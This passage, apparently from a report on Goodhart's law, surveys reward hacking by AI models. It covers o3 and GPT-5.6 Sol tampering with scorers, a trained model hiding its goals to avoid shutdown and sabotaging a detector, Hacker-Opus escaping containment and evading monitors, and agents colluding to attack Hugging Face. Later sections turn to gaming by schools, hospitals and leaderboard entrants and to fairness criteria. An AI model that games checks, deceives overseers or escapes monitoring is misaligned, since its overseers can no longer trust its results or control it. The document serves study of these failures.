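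This means that a score near 100 per cent on these benchmarks is weak evidence of ability unless someone has checked how the agent got it. It doesn't show that any company's published score came from cheating, because the team designed its agent to cheat.

### Cheating by models that nobody told to cheat

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, tests them on software and AI-research tasks that it tried to make hard to cheat on. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that still raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, or by accessing an answer used to check their work. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. The program also interfered with the timing, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

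METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI-research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. But the RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software, so the cause is uncertain.

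The true rates may be higher. On RE-Bench, METR's staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so cheating can't be distinguished from a good solution by its score, and METR used another language model to flag runs for people to check. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, the language model found four cases of cheating and the search for high scores found three, with two in common. If the methods missed cases independently, the usual estimate of the total would be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found between them. But the total could be larger, because both methods would probably miss subtle cheating.

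*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also supports using a language model as a judge to detect cheating. It set programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy and compared three ways of detecting it. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, while extra tests hidden from the agent added very little.

It is not always clear what counts as cheating. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often wrongly assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model might have learnt the behaviour by cheating in training, though it admits that looking for answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

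The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, so ignorance could explain why its boat circled the lagoon, but that explanation is less plausible for o3. After o3 planned to return the stored answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

METR tested whether added instructions would stop o3 from cheating on one task, running the task 20 times with each instruction. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. METR thinks o3 could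 probably tell the situation was contrived, so it might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

METR knows of only one case in which a person attempting its tasks cheated like this, even though people earned money for good scores. But they also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Models receive no reward for their scores on METR's tests. METR explains the cheating as behaviour they learnt during training, in environments that resemble the tests, and carried over. As with the boat, this explanation leaves open whether such a model pursues reward or has only learnt a habit.

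### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

METR sums up a model's ability as a "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not measure how long the model can keep running.

In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model sometimes uncovered information about hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

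| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its time horizon is shorter than 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer than 40 hours. If the four cheating attempts are left out, the model succeeds in three of six attempts and its horizon is 40 hours.

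Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task without cheating. This may be too harsh, since a model might cheat on tasks it could do. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model has skills it did not show. Leaving out the runs with cheating makes neither assumption, but it removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. The resulting interval ranges from less than two days' work to more than five years.

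METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test results from OpenAI. OpenAI had a contractual right to review and approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

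### Whether learning to cheat leads to worse behaviour

METR considered most of the cheating it saw in 2025 fairly harmless. The programs usually failed in obvious ways, and the models openly described what they were doing. Cheating would be more serious if learning to cheat changed a model's behaviour in other situations. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested this possibility in an experiment published in November 2025.

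*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the design of Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic's researchers began with a language model trained only on general text. They told it about certain ways to cheat, either through hints in its instructions or by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for its own models, where these ways of cheating worked. Finally, they tested its behaviour on matters unrelated to those tasks.

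The model learnt to cheat, as the researchers expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be well behaved, without being trained to. When the researchers asked for help with code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that it should hide this to avoid being shut down, then told them its goal was to help people.

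IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports in its headline that the model hid dangerous intent 70 per cent of the time. That figure applies to the researchers' test questions and does not measure how often such a model would lie in ordinary use. The article also reports Anthropic's view that the model was not actually dangerous, because standard safety tests could still detect its behaviour.

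Training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only by chatting could have missed the problem. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the Anthropic study found three measures that worked: preventing the cheating, more varied safety training, and a method called inoculation prompting.

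Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. The Decoder reports that this greatly reduced the sabotage and deception, while strict warnings against cheating made them much worse. The model can still cheat in training, but the method aims to stop this from leading to other bad behaviour.

In Turner's account, training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, which suggests why this might work. When a model cheats despite a warning, each reward strengthens its disregard for instructions, whereas a model that cheats with permission isn't disobeying, so the reward doesn't reinforce rule-breaking. Anthropic's researchers give a similar explanation, that the model no longer associates cheating with harmful behaviour in general.

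Anthropic reported a related result in October 2025. Researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, with instructions that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. Anthropic now uses this technique, called inoculation prompting, when it trains Claude, in case some cheating goes undetected.

In the original experiment, the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits in advance and chose tasks on which the exploits worked, which limits what we can infer from the results. Outsiders also could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic has not released its training environments or Claude's parameters.

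Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute therefore tried to reproduce the result with four openly available models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. They made a set of competitive programming problems vulnerable to three kinds of cheating and wrote roughly 70,000 documents describing them. All four models learnt to cheat under most training settings when their instructions included hints, but only two did with the documents alone.

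Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The overall score was the average rate of misbehaviour across six tests. In the worst run that used only the documents, the score was 12.8 per cent, mostly because the model framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time in one test. The other five tests averaged about 2.4 per cent. When the researchers accidentally combined documents and hints, the largest model misbehaved less than a control model that had the same training without the opportunity to cheat.

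The invented documents may also explain some of the effect. Anthropic found that they did not increase misbehaviour before reinforcement learning began, but in the reproduction they increased it in two of the four models before those models had learnt to cheat. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning alone learnt to cheat without becoming seriously misaligned. The evidence that cheating by itself makes a model malicious is therefore mixed.

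Golechha and colleagues also found that the KL penalty had an unexpected effect. Models trained with it still learnt to cheat, but they wrote in their reasoning that they were solving the problem honestly. Presumably the penalty discouraged reasoning about cheating, because the starting model would rarely have written it. If the same thing happens in commercial training, people who read a model's reasoning to detect cheating could miss it.

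### A larger experiment in August 2026

Anthropic's follow-up removed some of the artificial features. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) extensively trained a model as large as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew to be vulnerable. They think a real training run could plausibly look like this if the developer had made little effort to prevent cheating.

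The researchers then put this model, which they call Hacker-Opus, into simulations based on recent security incidents. It broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it attacked an outside system after describing that system as real. In other tests it tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so it could cheat.

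Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved, however, when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaviour would not earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. This is a narrower problem than the general malice of the 2025 model. The findings are also relevant to the dispute over whether trained systems pursue reward, because the model's written reasoning expressed a strong desire for a high score and it behaved differently when a grader was present.

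That evidence is not proof, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which is to give a model contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the model's behaviour follows those beliefs, that is better evidence that it seeks reward than its reasoning alone.

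Before it was trained on vulnerable environments, the model never launched an unauthorised attack in these simulations. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to the real incidents. But comparing the model before and after training does not separate the effect of cheating from the effect of extensive reinforcement learning. Separating them would require a model given the same amount of training in environments where cheating did not work, like the control in the UK institute's study.

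### The attack on Hugging Face

One of those simulations was based on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

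METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, but in the corresponding simulation Hacker-Opus tried to fetch the answer key. Either kind of information could raise a score without improving the ability the evaluation was meant to measure. The agents' attack combined both problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It was reward hacking because the agents targeted the scorer, and it had a side effect because it harmed a company that had no part in the test.

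METR interprets what the agents were trying to do, but does not establish how they came to behave that way. The simulations make it more plausible that cheating during training caused the behaviour, but Anthropic ran them on its own model, which was trained differently from OpenAI's agents.

### Rates at the end of 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, published comparative rates of reward hacking on 1 December 2026 as part of its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Gray Swan (2026) reports that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, gives figures for individual models.

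| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

According to the news report, models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot with publicly available parameters were among the worst. The two accounts do not quite agree, because the report gives 0.8 per cent as the lowest rate, and GPT-6.2 Astra is not among the five models that Gray Swan names.

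The test set has only 25 scenarios. One case of cheating in 25 single runs would give a rate of 4 per cent, so Gray Swan must have run at least some scenarios more than once to get 0.8 per cent. Repeated runs measure a model's behaviour in those scenarios more precisely, but they provide little information about its behaviour in others. Even if a model never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, its true rate across similar scenarios could be as high as 11 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

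The differences among the best models mean little. The gap between Grok and Gemini Flash may also mean little, because a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points if a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large for the margin of error to explain.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It also runs private evaluations for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's models did badly.

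These rates are not comparable with METR's, because the tasks and definitions differ. The UK AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. It treats its rates as lower bounds, since the language model that looks for cheating may miss some of it.

A low rate of detected cheating can mean that a model rarely cheats, or that it cheats in ways the test does not detect. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying behaviour. Qi and colleagues say that ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of Hacker-Opus's problems, which is a reason for caution about models that appear to behave well. METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat less visibly. METR also wrote that if blatant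 cheating disappeared, it would need to check more carefully for subtle cheating.

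## People and organisations that are scored

The optimiser in the cases so far was usually a training algorithm or an AI system, but it can also be the person or firm being scored. Once a score determines who gets a job, a bonus or a university place, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not improve the quality it is supposed to indicate. This is both the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law and the corruption pressure in Campbell's law.

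### Strategic classification

The number of books in a family's home is a good predictor of how well a child does at school. An admissions office could use it to choose pupils, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between the Jury and the Contestant.

The Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, a rule that gives each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The Contestant sees the rule and can change their features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). The payoffs are

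Contestant: f(y) − c(x, y)

Jury: the probability that f(y) = h(x)

where h(x) is the correct decision for the person's original features. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant changes their features only if they can reach an accepted y for less than 2.

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 70, scores are whole numbers, and passing is worth 12 units of effort to every candidate. Gaining a point takes 1 unit through polish, such as memorising phrases that examiners like, and 3 units through skill. A candidate who would score 60 needs ten more points, which take 10 units through polish or 30 through skill. The candidate chooses polish, passes and ends up 2 units better off. Everyone who would score between 59 and 69 can benefit in the same way, passing without becoming more skilled.

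If the examiners want to pass only candidates whose unpolished score is at least 70, they can raise the pass mark to 81. A candidate at 69 would then need 12 points of polish, which cost as much as passing is worth, so the candidate has no reason to buy them. A candidate at 70 needs only 11 and still gains by buying them. The examiners now pass exactly the candidates they want to pass, which gives the Jury the highest possible payoff.

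However, an honest candidate at 71, who used to pass without any polish, must now add ten points of it, which reduces the net benefit of passing from 12 to 2. Only candidates who would score 81 or more without polish avoid this loss. The Jury's payoff does not include it, so the loss is an unmentioned feature in the sense used earlier.

The examiners could work out the right pass mark because they knew what polish costs. Hardt and colleagues prove that a Jury can learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently from labelled examples when the cost is "separable", meaning that it has the form

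c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

The cost of polish has this form because it equals the number of points added. For more general costs, even approximating the best rule well is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case.

Hardt and colleagues think an examiner can't rely on keeping the rule secret, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. They tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the researchers had misjudged how hard gaming was for them.

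### Gaming and improvement

In this game the correct decision depends on a person's original features, so any change they make can only mislead the Jury. This assumption is reasonable when people buy books they never read, but not when they study. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) points out that assessment can motivate people as well as identify the best of them, and that some of the effort it motivates goes into real improvement. It works out when an evaluator can design a rule that makes people choose the kind of effort the evaluator wants.

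In the exam, changing the pass mark cannot achieve this. A point of polish always takes a third as much effort as a point of skill, so nobody works on skill, whatever the pass mark. The examiners would have to change the relative effort, perhaps by setting unfamiliar questions that raise the effort needed for a point of polish to 4 units. With the pass mark back at 70, a candidate at 67 would then gain three points of skill for 9 units of effort. A candidate at 66 would need 12 units and would have no reason to try.

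*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where manipulation takes less effort than improvement but is less reliable. Moving the threshold changes which people manipulate and which improve, but the overall pattern depends only on how much effort each option takes and how effective it is. People just below the threshold choose manipulation, because they run little risk of falling short.

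Repeated tests can also favour improvement if skill lasts and polish doesn't. The candidate at 60 would spend 10 on polish before every exam, or 30 once on skill, so someone who expects to take at least four exams would spend less by choosing skill. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) studies a long series of tests designed to encourage improvement. In its simulations, people who never gamed did better than people who mixed gaming and improvement at random.

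All of this can happen without people confusing the score with what it stands for. The candidate who buys polish may know that it isn't skill. Some people, though, do come to value a score for its own sake, which philosophers call value capture.

### Teachers who changed the answers

Researchers can rarely measure how common gaming is, because people hide it. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) estimated it for Chicago's public schools, where some teachers and administrators cheated on their pupils' behalf. Jacob and Levitt had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a standardised test, between 1993 and 2000.

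Two signs suggest that a teacher has altered answer sheets. The class's scores jump that year and then stagnate or fall, because the pupils have learnt nothing extra. The sheets also contain odd patterns, such as identical answers to a run of consecutive questions, or correct answers to hard questions from pupils who got easy ones wrong. In one suspect class, over half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. The class's average rose by 1.7 school years, compared with a typical gain of 0.9, and dropped the year after.

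Either sign can appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted the classes with both and subtracted the number they would expect without cheating. In its simplest form, the estimate is

cheating classes = classes with both signs − N × S × A

where N is the number of classes, and S and A are the shares of honest classes with suspicious scores and suspicious answers. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and both shares are 10 per cent. Chance alone would then produce 10 classes with both signs. If there are actually 50, about 40 of them cheated, and the probability that any particular one did is about 80 per cent. The real estimate also allows for some correlation between the two signs in honest classes.

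Jacob and Levitt found cheating in about 200 classes a year, or 4 to 5 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because their method could not detect teachers who allowed extra time, and they deliberately left out teachers who filled in blank answers at random. When they tested the method on answer sheets they had doctored themselves, it also missed many moderate cases.

A later experiment gives good reason to trust the method. In spring 2002 the school system retested over 100 classes, as Jacob and Levitt report in *Catching Cheating Teachers*. Scores fell sharply in classes where the method had identified likely cheating, but held up in randomly chosen classes and in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers.

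Cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996, Chicago put schools with low reading scores on probation and required minimum scores for pupils in certain grades to move up. Cheating then rose sharply in classes with many weak pupils, but not in average or stronger classes. It was rarer in classes where more pupils had scores that did not count.

### Penalties for hospital readmissions

The evidence on American hospitals is much harder to interpret. In 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which penalises hospitals when too many patients are readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia among patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. A hospital can reduce readmissions by looking after patients better or by turning them away when they come back,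 and patients who die at home do not count as readmissions.

*The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has succeeded for beneficiaries*, by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, makes the case for the programme. Between 2010 and 2016, readmission rates fell by 3.6 percentage points for heart attacks, 3.0 for heart failure and 2.3 for pneumonia, compared with 1.7 for conditions outside the programme. The commission found little sign that hospitals had simply moved patients to emergency departments or observation beds, which do not count as admissions. It puts the savings at about $2 billion a year. The commission had recommended readmission penalties in 2008, so it was partly evaluating its own proposal.

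Some of the improvement in readmission rates came from a change in the format of Medicare claims. Medicare adjusts the rates for how ill a hospital's patients are, using the diagnoses on earlier claims. Before 2011 a claim had room for nine or ten diagnoses, and a new electronic format then allowed 25. With more diagnoses recorded, patients appeared sicker, so the same number of readmissions produced a lower adjusted rate.

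Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, removed this effect by using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. The extra decline after the programme's announcement shrank by 48 per cent. Hospitals did not have to cheat for the proxy to improve in this way. Once the researchers also allowed for different starting rates, the decline was no larger than among conditions and hospitals outside the programme. They conclude that the penalties either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies suggested.

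Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that faced stronger and weaker incentives and attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties. About half of the decrease reflects better care, and the rest came from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively. On this evidence, the penalties caused both improvement and something close to gaming, though some of the patients hospitals did not readmit may have been better off at home.

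The most serious accusation is that the penalties caused deaths. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) compared four 30-month periods. Among heart failure patients, the share who died within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the programme, then by 0.49 after its announcement and 0.52 after the penalties began. Deaths after pneumonia also rose faster than before. Most of the increase was among patients who died without returning to hospital, as one would expect if hospitals were refusing people who needed a bed.

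Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, analysed monthly figures from the same insurance scheme and reached a different conclusion. Deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising since 2007, and the trend did not change significantly at the announcement or the first penalties. This earlier start may explain part of the disagreement, but it cannot explain all of it. If deaths were flat until the end of 2006 and then rose steadily, a comparison of 30-month periods would show a second increase about a third larger than the first, even with no change in the trend. Wadhera and colleagues found a second increase about 80 per cent larger.

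Counting deaths from discharge can also mislead because, if hospitals send patients home sooner, some deaths that would have happened in hospital happen after discharge instead. Wadhera and colleagues therefore also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, and found no significant increase linked to the penalties for any of the three conditions. MedPAC adjusted for patients' health and found that mortality fell for all three, although the new claim format could also have made this result look better than it was if the adjustment used diagnosis codes.

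*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* found more heart failure deaths than projected among white patients, but no significant excess among Black patients. It found no significant excess of pneumonia deaths in either group. The evidence that hospitals became more selective is therefore stronger than the evidence that patients died as a result, though a small increase in heart failure deaths remains possible.

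### AI developers and the Chatbot Arena

AI companies face the same temptation with public leaderboards. In Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula. Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were using these ratings to judge billions of dollars of investment.

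A developer can raise its benchmark score by choosing which model to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let companies test many models privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private models from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Publishing only the best result is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, and it selects for lucky votes as well as quality.

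To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but a company would benefit from that noise by choosing the best of several scores. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points. A company that entered 27 identical models with errors of that size and published the highest score would gain about 20 points on average.

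The dispute is mostly about how large this gain is and how long it lasts. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten private models in one simulation, but about 50 points from twenty in another passage. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. The gain from luck does disappear, but a company may have had its publicity by then.

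LMArena also argues that private tests benefit everyone by helping companies find their best models. That is fair if the Arena's voters want what other users want. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result is not reliable evidence about the Arena itself.

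The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew private testing was available. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena depends on its reputation. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

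### When targets work

Despite these failures, measuring people and organisations can reveal neglect. The review *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* describes a study of 124,287 records of heart failure patients, in which those from poorer areas were more likely to return to hospital and more likely to die. Without such records, each hospital would see only its own patients and might never notice the pattern.

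Numbers can also limit favouritism. An examiner with a published pass mark has less room to admit a friend's child than one who relies on personal impressions. Even Singh and colleagues' argument that the Arena favoured large companies relied on counts of private tests and votes.

Targets can also produce real gains. Gupta found that the readmission penalties improved care and reduced deaths from heart attacks. But Gupta, David and Kim, in *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, found that when the penalties led a home health care firm to give some heart patients more care, readmissions did not appear to fall.

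As in the exam, whether a target works seems to depend largely on how hard it is to improve compared with gaming the measure. A hospital could reduce readmissions by planning discharges better, which was probably manageable. A Chicago teacher with a weak class might have needed years of good teaching to bring it up to the minimum score, but could change the pupils' answers in an afternoon. That would explain why cheating rose only in classes with many weak pupils.

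Gaming is also easier when people control the record of their own performance. Chicago's school staff erased stray marks and darkened faint answers on the answer sheets before sending them off, so they had both access to the sheets and an excuse to alter them. Arena developers could decide which scores the public saw. Hospitals had less control over the count of readmissions, because Medicare could see claims from every hospital, but they could still decide whom to admit. A measure that the organisation does not control, such as a retest or a count of deaths, makes it easier to distinguish improvement from gaming.

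Incentives also depend on how the reward is tied to the score. Jacob and Levitt blame "bright line rules", under which a single point can decide the whole outcome. Removing the threshold reduces the incentive to game the exam, but it can also remove the incentive to improve. If the exam had no pass mark and spread the reward of 12 evenly over the 20 points from 60 to 80, each point would be worth 0.6. Gaining a point takes 1 unit of effort through polish and 3 through skill, so nobody would find either worthwhile.

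## Numerical criteria of fairness

A decision system can do well overall and still treat one group of people much worse than another. Researchers have therefore proposed fairness criteria, which are numerical conditions on a system's results across groups, and developers now adjust systems to meet them. Each criterion is a proxy for fairness, which *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

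### Three criteria applied to one table

Suppose a court's risk tool labels 100 defendants in group A and 100 in group B as high or low risk. Researchers later find that 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B reoffended. These percentages are the groups' base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, high-risk label | 40 | 16 |
| Reoffended, low-risk label | 10 | 4 |
| Did not reoffend, high-risk label | 10 | 4 |
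| Did not reoffend, low-risk label | 40 | 76 |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the tool to give the high-risk label to the same share of each group. The tool does not meet this criterion, because it gives the label to 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

Equal predictive value requires a high-risk label to be right equally often in each group. This criterion holds because 80 per cent of the people with the label reoffended in both group A (40 of 50) and group B (16 of 20).

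Equal error rates requires the groups to have the same miss rate and the same false positive rate. The miss rate, the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk, is 20 per cent in both groups. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk, is 20 per cent in group A (10 of 50) but 5 per cent in group B (4 of 80). The criterion is not met, because a defendant who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B.

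### Why the criteria conflict

The gap in false positive rates follows from the other figures. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its predictive value, FNR its miss rate and FPR its false positive rate. In a group of N people, the tool correctly labels p × (1 − FNR) × N of them high risk. For each correct label it gives (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − p) × N people who did not reoffend gives Chouldechova's equation:

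FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If both groups have a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2, the product of the last two factors is 0.2 for each. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false positive rate must be 20 per cent for group A and 5 per cent for group B.

The court could instead give up equal predictive value. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent, the tool would have to label 12 more non-reoffenders high risk, which would lower the predictive value in that group from 80 to 50 per cent. Demographic parity, with 50 per cent of each group labelled high risk, would lower it to at most 40 per cent, because only 20 of the 50 people labelled high risk in group B could be reoffenders.

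A public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts, centred on this conflict. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk score had the same predictive value for both groups. The two claims are compatible. In the Broward County data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal predictive values and equal miss rates, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

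Chouldechova also calculates how such a gap affects prison sentences. If a high-risk label adds two years, non-reoffenders in group A serve an extra 0.4 years on average, compared with 0.1 years in group B.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem for tools that give each person a probability. One of its conditions is calibration, which means, for example, that in each group 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The theorem's other conditions are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too.

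Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x that of everyone else. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + p·y = p

For group A, with p = 0.5, this simplifies to x + y = 1. For group B, with p = 0.2, it simplifies to 4x + y = 1. If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the tool identifies every reoffender with certainty.

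### The exceptions

The theorem therefore has two exceptions. Perfect prediction satisfies all three conditions. When the base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score also satisfies them, because the two equations are then identical, but such a score cannot distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can approximately meet all three conditions only in situations close to one of these exceptions.

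Demographic parity is harder to reconcile with calibration, because the average of a group's calibrated scores equals its base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore have different average scores, even when prediction is perfect.

Yes-or-no labels allow another exception. A tool that never gives a false alarm has a predictive value of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, and it can still miss half the reoffenders in each. Such a tool meets the criteria of equal predictive value and equal error rates, even though the base rates differ and its predictions are imperfect. It fails the stricter condition of calibration, because people labelled low-risk reoffend at different rates in the two groups. With the base rates in the table, a third of them would reoffend in group A (25 of 75) and a ninth in group B (10 of 90).

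These limits don't depend on how a tool works, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a human judge who assigns risk faces them too. Their theorem doesn't determine which criterion a court should give up, and they don't recommend one.

### Choosing the wrong people

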